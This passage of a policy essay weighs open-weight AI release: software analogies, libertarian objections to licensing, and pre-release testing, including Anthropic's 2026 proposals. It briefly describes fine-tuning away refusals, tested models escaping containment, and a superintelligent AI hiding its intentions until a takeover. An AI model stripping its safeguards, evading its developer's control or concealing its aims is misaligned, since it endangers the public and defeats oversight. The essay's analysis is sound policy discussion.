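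They ask policymakers to provide more computing power for start-ups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defend distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, but accept targeted legal action against unlawful copying. They do not ask developers to publish the data or code behind their models.

The arguments based on access, competition and control don't require anyone to understand the weights. A business can save money with a model it doesn't understand at all, as long as the model works. Only the safety argument relies on scrutiny, so only that argument depends on weights resembling source code.

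### How far the software analogy holds

A programmer can read the source code of Linux and follow what each part does. Nobody can read a model's weights that way, but having them still helps outsiders study the model, in a way closer to running experiments than to reading code. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026), a study of people who run open models themselves, cites earlier research in which outsiders used weights to mount stronger test attacks and to interpret models more thoroughly.

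Outsiders can find faults in released models. On r/LocalLLaMA, the Reddit forum that Lee and colleagues studied, members accused developers of choosing flattering benchmarks and reported that some praised models failed the members' own tests. When one member measured how much quality a model lost when stored at lower precision, others added results for further versions. This is the kind of shared testing Linus's Law describes, and if Torvalds was right that finding a problem is harder than understanding it, much of the law's value applies to models too. But testers usually learn that a model misbehaves without learning why. The Open Source Initiative notes that without the training code or copies of the model saved during training, auditors cannot retrace how the developer made the model, which makes it harder to identify when and where a bias entered.

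The analogy with open-source software weakens when a model needs repair. A programmer can rewrite a faulty line of code, and others can read the new line and judge whether it is right. Repairing a model usually requires fine-tuning, and people can check the result only by testing again, which may not reveal what else has changed. The fix is therefore seldom obvious to anyone in Raymond's sense.

People improve open models together. One r/LocalLLaMA member published a fine-tuned model called WizardVicunaLM but could not afford to train larger versions, so others donated computing power and produced models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters.

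The same freedom lets people remove safeguards. The GNU Project says that if a program arbitrarily rejects meaningful inputs, users can make and share a version without the "arbitrary nuisance code". Many people who run models at home see a model's refusals as this kind of code, while the developer who trained the model to refuse sees them as a safety measure. The four freedoms don't distinguish between the two, so free-software principles allow users to remove the refusals in either case.

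Nobody can push a fix to every copy of an open-source program or a released model, and plenty of people run old versions of software. A security hole in a program usually endangers the person running it, so that person has a reason to update. But if a model will help someone make a weapon, the danger falls on other people, and anyone who wants that help will keep the old copy. Raymond could be relaxed about a botched release because users wanted the next version. That reasoning still applies to a model that translates badly, but not to one whose fault is useful to the person exploiting it.

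The last difference is whether users can rebuild what they were given. In an Open Source Initiative forum discussion, *Proposal to handle Data Openness in the Open Source AI definition*, a participant imagined that every working copy of PostgreSQL, a widely used database program, vanished overnight. Anyone with the source code could compile it again at once. If every copy of Llama's weights vanished, nobody without Meta's data and code could recreate them. This matters little to most users, because they could never afford the training. It matters more to a researcher who suspects that something in the training data caused a fault and would need to remove it and retrain the model to be sure.

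The open-source arguments about access, competition and customer control apply to model weights almost as well as to software, because they require only a copy that people can run and adapt. Public scrutiny can also reveal faults in a model, but it helps much less with correcting them than it does in software. Developers may still use the faults that outsiders find after release to improve the next model.

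Unlike the weights, many of the programs that run them, such as llama.cpp, are ordinary open-source software, so Raymond's argument applies to them without adjustment. The forum threads in the study include warnings about malicious model files, a problem that programmers can trace to particular code and fix.

### What the Open Source Initiative requires

Under the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Definition*, a developer must release more than weights to call an AI system open source. As InfoQ (2024) summarizes the definition, the developer must publish the weights and other parameters on approved terms, along with the complete code for processing the data and training the model. The developer must also describe where the training data came from and how people selected, labeled and processed it, in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Under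 version 1.0, even a developer who wants to call only the weights "open source" must supply the code and the information about the data.

The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI does not require developers to release the training data itself, and critics have attacked it for that. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, security expert Bruce Schneier argues that training data is a neural network's source code, because it is how developers program the model, so a definition that lets them withhold it "makes no sense". He suspects that the Initiative was captured by companies that wanted both secrecy and the open-source label. The Initiative answers that source code means the form people prefer for making changes, and that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily start from its training data. It also wants open-source AI to be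 possible in fields where the law prevents developers from sharing data.

People can use the source code of ordinary software both to change a program and to understand it. With a model, the weights are usually the best starting point for changes, but the training data reveals more about why the model behaves as it does. Schneier's complaint is therefore stronger than the Initiative's answer when the argument for openness is public scrutiny, but weaker when the argument is users' freedom to adapt the model.

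Open-source advocates agree that releasing weights alone is not enough. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) warns that the original developer's choices become defaults for everyone who builds on the model. Those choices spread widely, because about 200 models, or 0.01 percent of the total, account for nearly half of all downloads on Hugging Face. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, similarly argues in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight* that people can run open weights and train them further, but cannot customize or investigate them nearly as fully as they could an open-source system.

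Lack of money is one obstacle to better open releases. The Open Source Initiative cites Mozilla's finding that open models account for 20 percent of usage, measured by volume of text, but only 4 percent of revenue. Developers who earn little from a release have less to spend on documenting and maintaining it.

### What people who run open models want

People who download the models have the most reason to care about these definitions. The Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA is named after Meta's model but covers any model that people can run on their own machines. Lee and colleagues collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from the forum, covering March 2023 to January 2025. They used software to sort the posts into 56 topics, kept the 23 relevant to their questions, and chose heavily discussed threads from these and from posts that fitted no topic. One researcher read and coded the sample and discussed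 the interpretation with the rest of the team. The paper gives the sample size as 134 posts and 2,270 comments in one place and 124 posts in another.

Members disagreed about what "open source" should mean. Lee and colleagues call those who defended a strict meaning purists, but the purists also disagreed with one another. Some wanted developers to release everything needed to rebuild a model, including its data. One researcher in this group complained that no paper since the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, had been replicable. Others started from traditional software licenses, which do not require a developer to open every icon or image that comes with a program. They put weights in the same category, so they considered it enough to release the code that runs a model, without the weights.

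Pragmatists thought the argument missed the point. Hardly anyone could afford to retrain a large model, so one member called the source "economically useless" and valued the finished weights more. Another thought Meta's releases were in the "spirit" of open source, though they didn't meet the definition. Pragmatists knew companies published models for commercial reasons and did not much mind as long as both sides benefited.

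Their own reasons for using open models were mostly practical. Members complained that companies changed closed models without warning, which broke their work. One used a model in therapy and had to keep patients' words private. Another calculated that processing eight billion tokens, the fragments of text that models work with, cost $20 in electricity at home and $400 through the cheapest online service. Many also found closed models' refusals paternalistic. These benefits are close to the customer control promised in the July letter, and they do not depend on reading or rebuilding the model.

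Members were hostile to regulation. They saw safety rules as a way for large companies to shut out rivals, and objected to the "kill switch" in SB 1047, the vetoed California bill. Some predicted that if trusted sites stopped hosting models, people would get them from less secure sources. Lee and colleagues report that members saw little risk in misuse, reasoning that bad actors will exist whether or not models are available. The researchers' coding looks more even, with 14 passages that treat risk as high and 14 that treat it as low. This may be compatible with their summary, since their example of high perceived risk is about companies that sell artificial relationships and harvest data, not open weights.

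The study is good evidence of how these users reason, but not of how many hold each view. It counts coded passages rather than members, Reddit's users are disproportionately young and male, and people who join a forum about running open models already like them. The posts also stop in January 2025, when open models were much less capable than they are now.

### What would be too dangerous to publish

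Stallman's Freedom 0 lets any person or organization use a program for any purpose, with no exception for dangerous uses. The GNU Project holds that a free license must not make obeying export controls a condition of use, unless the controls are trivial. But the four freedoms apply to distributed copies, and the project accepts that people may keep their modified versions private. A free-software advocate could therefore agree that a developer should keep a dangerous model private, while rejecting a license that gave it to everyone but banned its use in weapons research. The free software definition does not specify how dangerous a model must be to justify withholding it.

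Some r/LocalLLaMA members argue that bad actors will always exist, but this argument would apply equally to a harmless model and a catastrophic one. Telling the two apart requires evidence about how much a particular model helps bad actors, which this argument doesn't include.

Raymond's reasoning implies a limit on early release, although he was writing about operating systems and did not state one. Early release makes sense when users can report a failure and developers can correct it before it does much damage, but not when the first serious failure could kill many people and nobody can withdraw the copies. So an advocate of open source could support publishing nearly every current model and still want to hold back one that gave real help with a biological weapon.

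The signatories of the July letter come close to this position without stating it. They endorse benchmarks and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and they want protections tied to demonstrated harms. The letter leaves open whether a harm must happen to count as demonstrated or whether a test before release can demonstrate it. If the harm must happen first, protections will come after the weights are out. If a test is enough, the signatories have accepted the principle of withholding some models and disagree with Anthropic mainly about who should run the tests and whether the law should require them.

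## The market-libertarian case against permission to release

Market libertarians object to laws that require a developer to get an official's permission before publishing a model. They doubt that the official can know enough to decide well, and they expect large companies to end up steering the decision. They don't object to a company testing its own model, or to a customer refusing to buy an untested one.

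### What a regulator can know

The doubt about knowledge goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no planner ever has all the facts an economy depends on, because separate people hold them in incomplete and often contradictory pieces. A shipper, for example, knows which steamers are about to sail half-empty, a detail that official statistics leave out. Hayek therefore wanted the "man on the spot" to make the decisions, using prices to learn the little he needs to know about everyone else. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, whether or not they know why.

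The Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, applied this argument to weights in the Commerce Department's 2024 consultation. Chilson and Whitehair (2024), in *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration*, asked whether a regulator could gather enough information to improve on what the market would do anyway. They thought this especially hard for general-purpose models, because the harms that worried the government would all come from how people used a model, and nobody could list those uses in advance.

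Chilson and Whitehair compared models to electricity. Governments regulate power stations and transmission lines for the dangers of generating and transmitting power. They deal with house fires by other means, such as electricians' licenses, product recalls and lawsuits, and nobody expects a power station to prevent every misuse of a socket. Chilson and Whitehair would likewise limit rules on models to the direct dangers of building them. The law already forbids lenders from using a model, open or closed, to discriminate against racial minorities.

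Hayek's argument applies well to the benefits of open models, since no official would have guessed that a therapist on r/LocalLLaMA needed to run a model at home to keep patients' words private. But Hayek accepted that well-chosen experts might command scientific knowledge best, though he added that someone must then choose them. Whether a model can guide a novice through growing a pathogen is close to a scientific question. A few biologists can investigate it, but ordinary users cannot answer it from daily experience. The knowledge problem is therefore a serious objection to having regulators weigh a model's overall value, but a much weaker objection to having them check for a few dangerous abilities.

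### Innovation without permission

The policy analyst Adam Thierer turned this general distrust of planning into a rule for new technology. His *Permissionless Innovation* (2016) proposes that governments allow experiments with new technologies and business models by default and deal with problems if they arise. Anyone who wants to restrict a technology beforehand would have to make a compelling case that it will do serious harm. He contrasts this with the precautionary principle, under which developers must first prove that their product is harmless.

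Thierer thinks people learn to handle a technology mainly by using it and making mistakes. He also expects people to overestimate new dangers, because they remember vivid events such as plane crashes and because established companies stir up fears to protect older products. One of his examples of excessive caution is the Food and Drug Administration's 2013 order that 23andMe stop marketing health information with its $99 genetic test. In Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation*, he argues that a strict precautionary principle would have banned planes, trains and cars, which were dangerous at first and became safer through trial and error.

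The history of transport supports him only in part. Early aircraft mostly endangered the people who chose to fly in them, and engineers could change the design after a crash. By contrast, people who download model weights can endanger strangers, and nobody can recall their copies.

### Compliance costs and regulatory capture

The suspicion that large companies will steer the rules owes most to the economist George Stigler, who argued in a 1971 article that industries generally obtain regulation and shape it to their own benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in that article, though it has become the usual name for his idea.

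Companies can benefit from a rule that costs them money if it hurts their rivals more. In a hypothetical example, a large company earns $2 billion a year from its models and a start-up earns $5 million. A licensing rule requires tests, paperwork and legal advice that cost $1 million per release, whatever the developer's size. That is 0.05 percent of the large company's annual revenue and 20 percent of the start-up's. If the start-up expected to make $800,000 from the release, it would now lose $200,000, so it drops the model and the large company has one fewer competitor.

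Developers who publish weights may feel such a cost more than closed developers of the same size, because open models bring in little revenue relative to how widely people use them.

Existing regulations have had the same effect. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman argues that even rules that improve health or safety on balance can weaken competition. Large drug companies can afford to prove that a new drug is safe and effective far more easily than small ones can. The Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, which Congress passed to make banks safer, drove many smaller banks out of business.

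Lawmakers can avoid much of this harm by exempting cheaper models. If the hypothetical rule covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, it would add less than one percent to any covered developer's training costs, and the start-up would probably pay nothing. The exemption would also have to protect people who fine-tune a large model that someone else trained. Otherwise the rule would burden the small developers who gain most from open weights.

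Several writers apply the theory to the current dispute. In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, an essay on a law-and-economics blog, Stout (2026) predicts that a ban on open weights would give a few American companies legal protection from competition and encourage them to seek more. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) suspects that Anthropic, which publishes no weights, wants conditions that would remove everything that makes open models good.

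These suspicions are reasonable, but they do not settle whether a given rule is a good one. Economists use the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" to refer to two groups that favored bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists on principle and the bootleggers for profit. A sincere safety advocate and a self-interested laboratory could likewise support the same test, and the laboratory's motive would not show that the test was useless. Stigler's theory is also less secure than its frequent use implies. Fifty years after his article appeared, ProMarket published an assessment that listed overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses and gave his famous sentence about industries acquiring regulation as the main example.

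### How a16z and the think tanks apply the argument

Andreessen Horowitz, known as a16z, is a technology venture capital firm that also lobbies on AI policy and spends money on elections. Its co-founder Marc Andreessen wrote Silicon Valley's best-known statement of the market view, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023). He calls the market a "discovery machine" and cites Hayek's knowledge problem as the reason central planning fails. He lists regulatory capture, monopolies and the precautionary principle among the enemies of progress. He also says there is a campaign against technology, whose names include "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "risk management".

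Andreessen argues that AI could prevent many deaths, from causes including disease and car crashes, and he calls the deaths that would result from delaying it "a form of murder". The manifesto does not estimate how many people would die because of a delay, and the same reasoning would also apply to deaths caused by a dangerous release. It does not mention model weights or open-source software, though its arguments against prior approval apply to them. a16z still promotes the manifesto. On January 1, 2026, the firm reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), a podcast episode in which its two founders discuss the essay.

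Two of the firm's policy staff, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), have since argued in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* that governments should punish people who use AI to do harm and leave the development of open models alone. Under the heading "Ban the bans", they urge state and federal lawmakers never to prohibit open models. They also warn against rules that amount to bans because no open developer could obey them, such as a requirement to revoke licenses, since open-source licenses are permanent. They object separately to rules that are harder on open developers than on others, such as the requirement in SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, that developers take reasonable care to ensure that people could trace a model's actions back to it. They do accept that the law may demand information about a model, but want the duty to fall on whoever originally trained it, because people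 who build on it later may not have the information.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington where Thierer now works, argues that restrictions do not achieve their purpose. In April 2026, Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected organizations so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers found them. According to R Street's *Model Panic*, two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, got results comparable to Mythos's within weeks by running several older open-weight models in parallel on the same code. R Street concludes that a government can control access to a particular model but not to the model's abilities, which others can obtain by other means.

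This is useful evidence about hacking, though the two firms had an easier task because Mythos had already found flaws in the code they searched. The conclusion also depends on capable models already being public, so it gives no reason to skip testing the first open model with a new and dangerous ability. Before that model's release, outsiders would have no public model that could reproduce the ability.

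The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, relies more on prices. Its *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate* cites a study which found that closed models cost six times as much as open ones on average, and that a shift to open models could have saved customers $24.8 billion in 2025. AT&T already uses open models for about a quarter of its AI work and expects the share to reach 80 percent. These figures show that a ban would be expensive, but they show much less about the cost of a test that delayed a release by a few weeks, since customers could keep using the open models they already had.

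### Subsidies, shared computers and national advantage

Ramaswamy and Perault want the government to give open models substantial help as well as leave them alone. They ask it to fund the development of open models for particular uses, pay for research, and require publicly funded researchers to release their non-sensitive data and code. They propose a National AI Competitiveness Institute that would give start-ups and researchers affordable access to computing power, data and evaluation tools. They also say that more developers would make open-source tools if federal agencies generally preferred them. They justify this help on national grounds, saying that 80 percent of developers who build with open-source tools use Chinese ones and that they want American companies and values at the foundation of the world's AI.

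None of these demands is libertarian. If officials can't know enough to judge a model, they also can't know enough to choose which projects deserve public computers. *Bonus Quotation of the Day* (2021), a post on the Hayek-focused blog Cafe Hayek, applies the knowledge problem to industrial policy and even to "a handful of protective tariffs and subsidies".

Ramaswamy and Perault defend public support by pointing to the national laboratories and land-grant universities, which long gave researchers equipment they could not afford themselves. They also argue that talk of restrictions after ChatGPT's release in 2022 probably discouraged American developers from publishing models and so helped China take the lead. If that is right, a market libertarian could still prefer to end the threat of restrictions without any public funding. The effect of that talk is hard to check, because Chinese companies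 had their own reasons to publish models.

The R Street Institute accepts a smaller role for the state. Its 2025 study, *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate*, recommends that Congress fund partnerships to test open models, consider tax incentives for start-ups that do such testing, and protect developers of low-risk models from some lawsuits. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a legal safe harbor for open weights.

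Chilson and Whitehair ask for no subsidies. Stout argues that the state does not need to supply a good that everyone can share, and cites open-source software as the standard example. He also rejects restrictions on Chinese models as protectionism, which puts him at odds with people who defend open weights mainly as a way for America to win. Andreessen's position is less clear. He wants America to be strong and sees no conflict between profits and a welfare system that protects the vulnerable, but his manifesto does not ask for AI subsidies.

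Dean Ball called the constitutional argument for open weights a good one in 2024, but he has since raised a market objection to them. Ball now works at OpenAI, though Interconnects' *Kimi K3* says he personally supports open models. In July 2026 he called open weights "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in the most advanced models. He warned of "full AI communism", in which the state would end up providing AI as public infrastructure if open weights came to dominate.

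Stout replies that free software did not end investment in computing. Linux became the basis for Android and much of cloud computing, and companies made their money from other products. He also argues that Ball cannot claim both that the most advanced models remain valuable and that open weights will remove the reason to build them, but both could be true. A new model might be very valuable for three months and still not earn back its training cost before an open model matched it. Whether that happens depends on how long the lead lasts and how much customers will pay for it.

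### Harm to outsiders

Customers can discipline a company by leaving if its product is bad. But people who die in an epidemic may never have bought anything from the company whose model helped cause it. Chilson and Whitehair would rely on legal action after harm occurs, but damages deter a company only up to the amount it can pay.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a release has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of harm and that the company is worth $5 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can lose no more than it has, so its expected loss is only $5 million. If it expected to make $10 million from the release, it would come out ahead, even though the expected harm to everyone else is a hundred times that amount.

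Stout would rely on the companies that provide access to models to prevent misuse, because they can see accounts, payments and patterns of use and can stop abuse most cheaply. This makes sense for closed models and for open models hosted by a company. But when someone runs a downloaded copy at home, no company can see how it is used or cut off access.

Libertarians usually reply that regulators make mistakes too, and that people notice some of them less. If an agency approves a harmful drug, the victims are easy to identify, but few people hear about the patients who died while waiting for a good one. Reason describes the campaign to let dying cancer patients try drugs the Food and Drug Administration has not yet approved.

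R Street cites the export controls that led to the June 2026 shutdown of Mythos and Fable as an example of poor AI regulation. The Chinese developer Zhipu released its open-weight GLM 5.2 the day after the shutdown began, and its founder publicly lamented the restriction of American models. Earlier, the White House had pressed Anthropic to limit Mythos without specific legal authority or a stated threshold, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Ball called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Libertarians can point to this as an example of how prior approval would work. Transformer draws the opposite lesson, that officials improvise because Congress has not given them proper rules.

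Supporters of regulation concede some of the difficulty. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, expect AI to be unusually hard to regulate well, partly because experts misjudge exponential growth. In early 2020, some epidemiologists dismissed COVID-19 as less prevalent than the flu. The International Energy Agency predicted for more than a decade that growth in solar power would level off or fall, while the industry kept growing by about 25 percent a year. These cases are a reason to distrust official forecasts, but in both the experts expected too little change, and a policy of waiting for harm before acting risks the same error.

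The reply about mistakes and delay is therefore strongest against slow or open-ended review. If a regulator had to decide within a month and developers could appeal a refusal, review would delay a good model's benefits by a month, whereas the approval of a catastrophic model could not be undone.

### Which dangers would justify prior approval

Thierer says that permissionless innovation is not an absolute rule, and he accepts that governments should restrict the possession of uranium and bazookas. He writes that precaution might make sense when a harm is highly probable, physical, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. He calls this narrower standard an "anti-catastrophe principle".

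A released model that helped people make a pathogen could cause physical, irreversible and catastrophic harm. Thierer's other two conditions are harder to meet, because the harm might come months after the release and its probability might be low. The hypothetical one-in-a-thousand disaster would fail his test even though its expected cost is $1 billion. Thierer omits probability in the text beside his list, so it is unclear how likely a catastrophe must be. He also asks for a cost-benefit analysis in each case, which would give some weight to a small chance of a very large loss.

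His uranium example is a problem for his allies. Uranium harms people mostly through what someone does with it, yet governments control who may have it instead of only punishing misuse. Chilson and Whitehair would exclude all dangers of use from rules on models, so their principle would exempt even a model that reliably helped people build weapons from a rule on release. They allow that "targeted interventions" may be necessary for specific harms but do not name one that would justify stopping publication.

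R Street's 2025 study proposes a voluntary checklist of rigorous tests for developers to run before release. It suggests further testing where the stakes are higher, such as when a power grid relies on an open model. But it rejects a formal approval process and does not say what should happen if a model fails. Ramaswamy and Perault praise the Commerce Department's 2024 report for considering how much risk openness adds, and for recommending that the government monitor open models without restricting them. This argument rests on evidence, so new evidence could overturn it. Yet they ask future lawmakers to refrain from bans, and they don't name any finding that would change their advice.

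## The case for testing before release

The case for testing begins roughly with Thierer's exception for catastrophic and irreversible harm. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues granted that open publication had brought large net benefits in software and in most AI up to then. They thought the models of 2023 arguably lacked the ability needed for the most extreme harms, such as new biological weapons. But they expected developers to build some models soon that would be too risky to publish, at least at first.

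Advocates of testing before release start from the fact that nobody can withdraw published weights. Their argument also depends on how easily people can remove a model's safeguards, and on whether attackers or defenders gain more from having a copy.

### What a test has to cover

Suppose testers ask a model for help with a toxin a hundred times and it refuses ninety-nine times. For a closed model, this result is useful evidence, because customers will meet the same refusals and the company can watch for people who keep trying. For an open-weight model, it shows very little, because anyone can train the refusals away in private. Seger and colleagues therefore wanted risk assessments to consider how people might fine-tune a model for misuse. Testers would have to remove the refusals, train the model further on relevant material and measure what it could do. Even a thorough test would leave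 some doubt, because people will later combine the model with other systems and change its behavior in ways that testers cannot foresee.

Better safeguards would weaken the case for holding models back. Özcan and colleagues describe research on safeguards that resist removal, on encrypting a model's parameters so that only people with a key can modify it, and on "unlearning", which tries to erase dangerous knowledge while leaving the rest intact. This work is at an early stage, and researchers do not yet know whether unlearned knowledge returns when an attacker retrains the model.

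The balance between attack and defense depends on the type of attack. A company can often repair a software flaw within days of learning about it. In the statement Anthropic published on July 27, 2026, Dario Amodei worries that biology is different. He thinks a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defending a population would take years even in the best case, and he gives the example of Operation Warp Speed, the US program that sped up COVID-19 vaccine production. He presents this as a worry that tests should investigate. If he is right, giving everyone the same model would not give defenders an equal chance, because they would still have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine.

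### Tiers of access

Özcan and colleagues want to replace the choice between open and closed with several levels of access. Most models would remain free to download. If a frontier model exceeded a danger threshold but would clearly help science, only verified researchers could download it, much as the UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to health data. Other researchers could use a sandbox, where they experiment with a model on someone else's computers without receiving the weights. They also raise the possibility that some future models will be too dangerous for any of these levels.

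The sandbox is the safer of the two restricted tiers because verified access works only if every recipient keeps the file secure. One leaked copy is enough to make a model permanently public, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model. But a sandbox takes away much of what people value in open weights, including the ability to keep their data on their own machines and to go on using a model after its developer stops supporting it.

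A common standard would at least stop one company from publishing what another considers too dangerous. Özcan and colleagues point out that Anthropic flagged its Claude Opus 4 as a potentially high risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could download, outscored Opus 4 on general benchmarks after an update in May 2025. The comparison shows that the decision to publish depended on which company had built the model, but not that R1 was equally dangerous, because those benchmarks did not measure help with weapons.

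OpenAI's first open-weight model in years gives some idea of how long testing can delay a release. The company promised to check the model against its internal safety framework, then postponed the release, citing safety concerns. It published the model in August 2025, within weeks of announcing the delay.

### Anthropic's statement of July 2026

Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a "public good", since they cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them. He opposed a ban on American companies using Chinese open models because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to mount cyberattacks or biological attacks. He added that such a ban would protect companies like his from competition.

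He asked instead for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to undergo compulsory tests before release. The tests would look for cyber and biological risks and for alignment problems, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. He praised industry proposals that would entirely exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He wrote that whether openness adds danger should "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". He acknowledged that new training methods might make open models safer.

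According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei asked for mandatory testing on June 10, five weeks before Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. The timing is some evidence against the suspicion that one competitor's success prompted the idea, though Anthropic already had many competitors in June.

### Whether testing amounts to a ban

In Techdirt (2026), Mike Masnick complains that Anthropic would take away everything good about open models. He objects mainly to the company's proposed crackdown on distillation. He calls safety testing "obviously important" and argues that it would catch dangerous abilities however a model had acquired them. But he expects that a legal requirement could turn testing into expensive box-checking that only the largest companies can afford, which would leave customers dependent on a few providers.

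Anthropic's own proposal would meet much of this objection by exempting smaller companies. The company's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) would cover only developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model at home would have no obligations under it. *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls exemptions below a capability threshold "the right structure" but warns that AI laboratories should not set the thresholds alone.

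Under the financial condition, a developer that earned $100 million and spent $400 million on research would be exempt from the tests however dangerous its model was, which conflicts with the July promise to test all sufficiently capable models. In its framework, Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and suggests adding a threshold based on models' abilities later. Lawmakers would then have to choose between exempting small companies and testing every dangerous model, unless the government paid for the small companies' tests.

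Masnick's objection has a more troubling version that does not depend on compliance costs. The AI industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Open Questions On Open Weights* on Astral Codex Ten. If every model with such abilities failed the test, the test would effectively ban good open models, because developers could publish only models well behind the best closed ones.

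Supporters of testing can best reply that a test should measure how much a release would add to what attackers can already do. A model that finds the same software flaws as existing tools adds little, so regulators could let it through. If a model finds many new flaws, the developer could delay release while software companies fix them. Seger and colleagues likewise thought that a model too risky to publish today might become safe to publish later, as society got better at withstanding attacks. Some valuable models would still fail the test, most likely because of biological risks, which defenders may need years to prepare for. Supporters of testing have to accept that loss and justify it with evidence about each model.

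Mishcon de Reya raises a different difficulty. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were closed, and OpenAI had deliberately weakened their refusals for a security evaluation. OpenAI took around ten days to identify the problem. A rule about release would not have prevented the break-in, because the models escaped during a test. Compulsory testing could therefore cause some of the accidents it is meant to prevent, unless there are also rules about how developers contain the models they test.

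### The draft bill of October 2026

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of an AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" (quoted in TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026).

Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. In *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Stanciuc (2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to issue the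 order. Independent evaluators would check the models and report any imminent risk to the department within 72 hours. The company being evaluated could pay them, as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

Safety advocates found Anthropic's draft bill much too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared it with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. According to LawAI, a legal research group, Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her to support the earlier draft of that act. Anthropic's bill set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits.

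Hashim also objected to the instructions for judges. The court would owe no deference to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and it would have to weigh the harm a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft did not require the court to weigh the harm of not blocking the model. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, so Calvin thought it might make a dangerous model harder to block than under existing law.

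Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse. He also conceded that the standard for using it must not be so high that the government never does. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, quotes this reply and rejects it in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). He wants the government to block a suspect model first and argue in court afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI cannot be undone. Cimino said that Anthropic had taken the bill's damage thresholds from California law but that it was probably time to reconsider them. He added that the company would revise the wording on state laws.

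Mowshowitz's argument is especially strong for open weights, because no later order can retrieve the copies. The draft's requirement that a risk be "imminent" also suits open weights poorly, because the first attack might come a year after publication. Unless the law makes the developer wait for the evaluators, the weights may already be out when a warning reaches Washington on the third day.

The draft would let officials block very few open models, which is hard to reconcile with the picture of Anthropic as wanting officials to suppress them. It could still burden developers with audits and paperwork, which was Masnick's narrower point. Amodei has again asked the federal government to impose his proposed rules on every frontier AI company, but Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the rules have met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

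### Alexander's case for waiting

Scott Alexander shares the libertarian dislike of depending on large companies. He thinks that if AI becomes central to life, open weights could determine whether people live as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs", because only a downloaded model belongs to its user. He also doubts that open weights can last, because he expects criminals to use them in a damaging attack and governments to respond with a ban. Even so, he declined in August 2026 to campaign for a ban.

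His reasons are partly political. He argues that voters and politicians dislike paying to prevent a disaster but react strongly, perhaps too strongly, once a small one has happened. He therefore thinks safety advocates should use their limited influence only on dangers for which the first warning would come too late. He includes a takeover by superintelligent AI, because such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready. He leaves out hacking, because a few billion dollars of damage would prompt a response long before the internet collapsed.

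He applies the same reasoning, with less confidence, to biological attacks. Most would-be bioterrorists are incompetent, and the median non-state attack in Wikipedia's list killed no one. AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so he expects an early attack to kill one or two people and alarm the government into acting.

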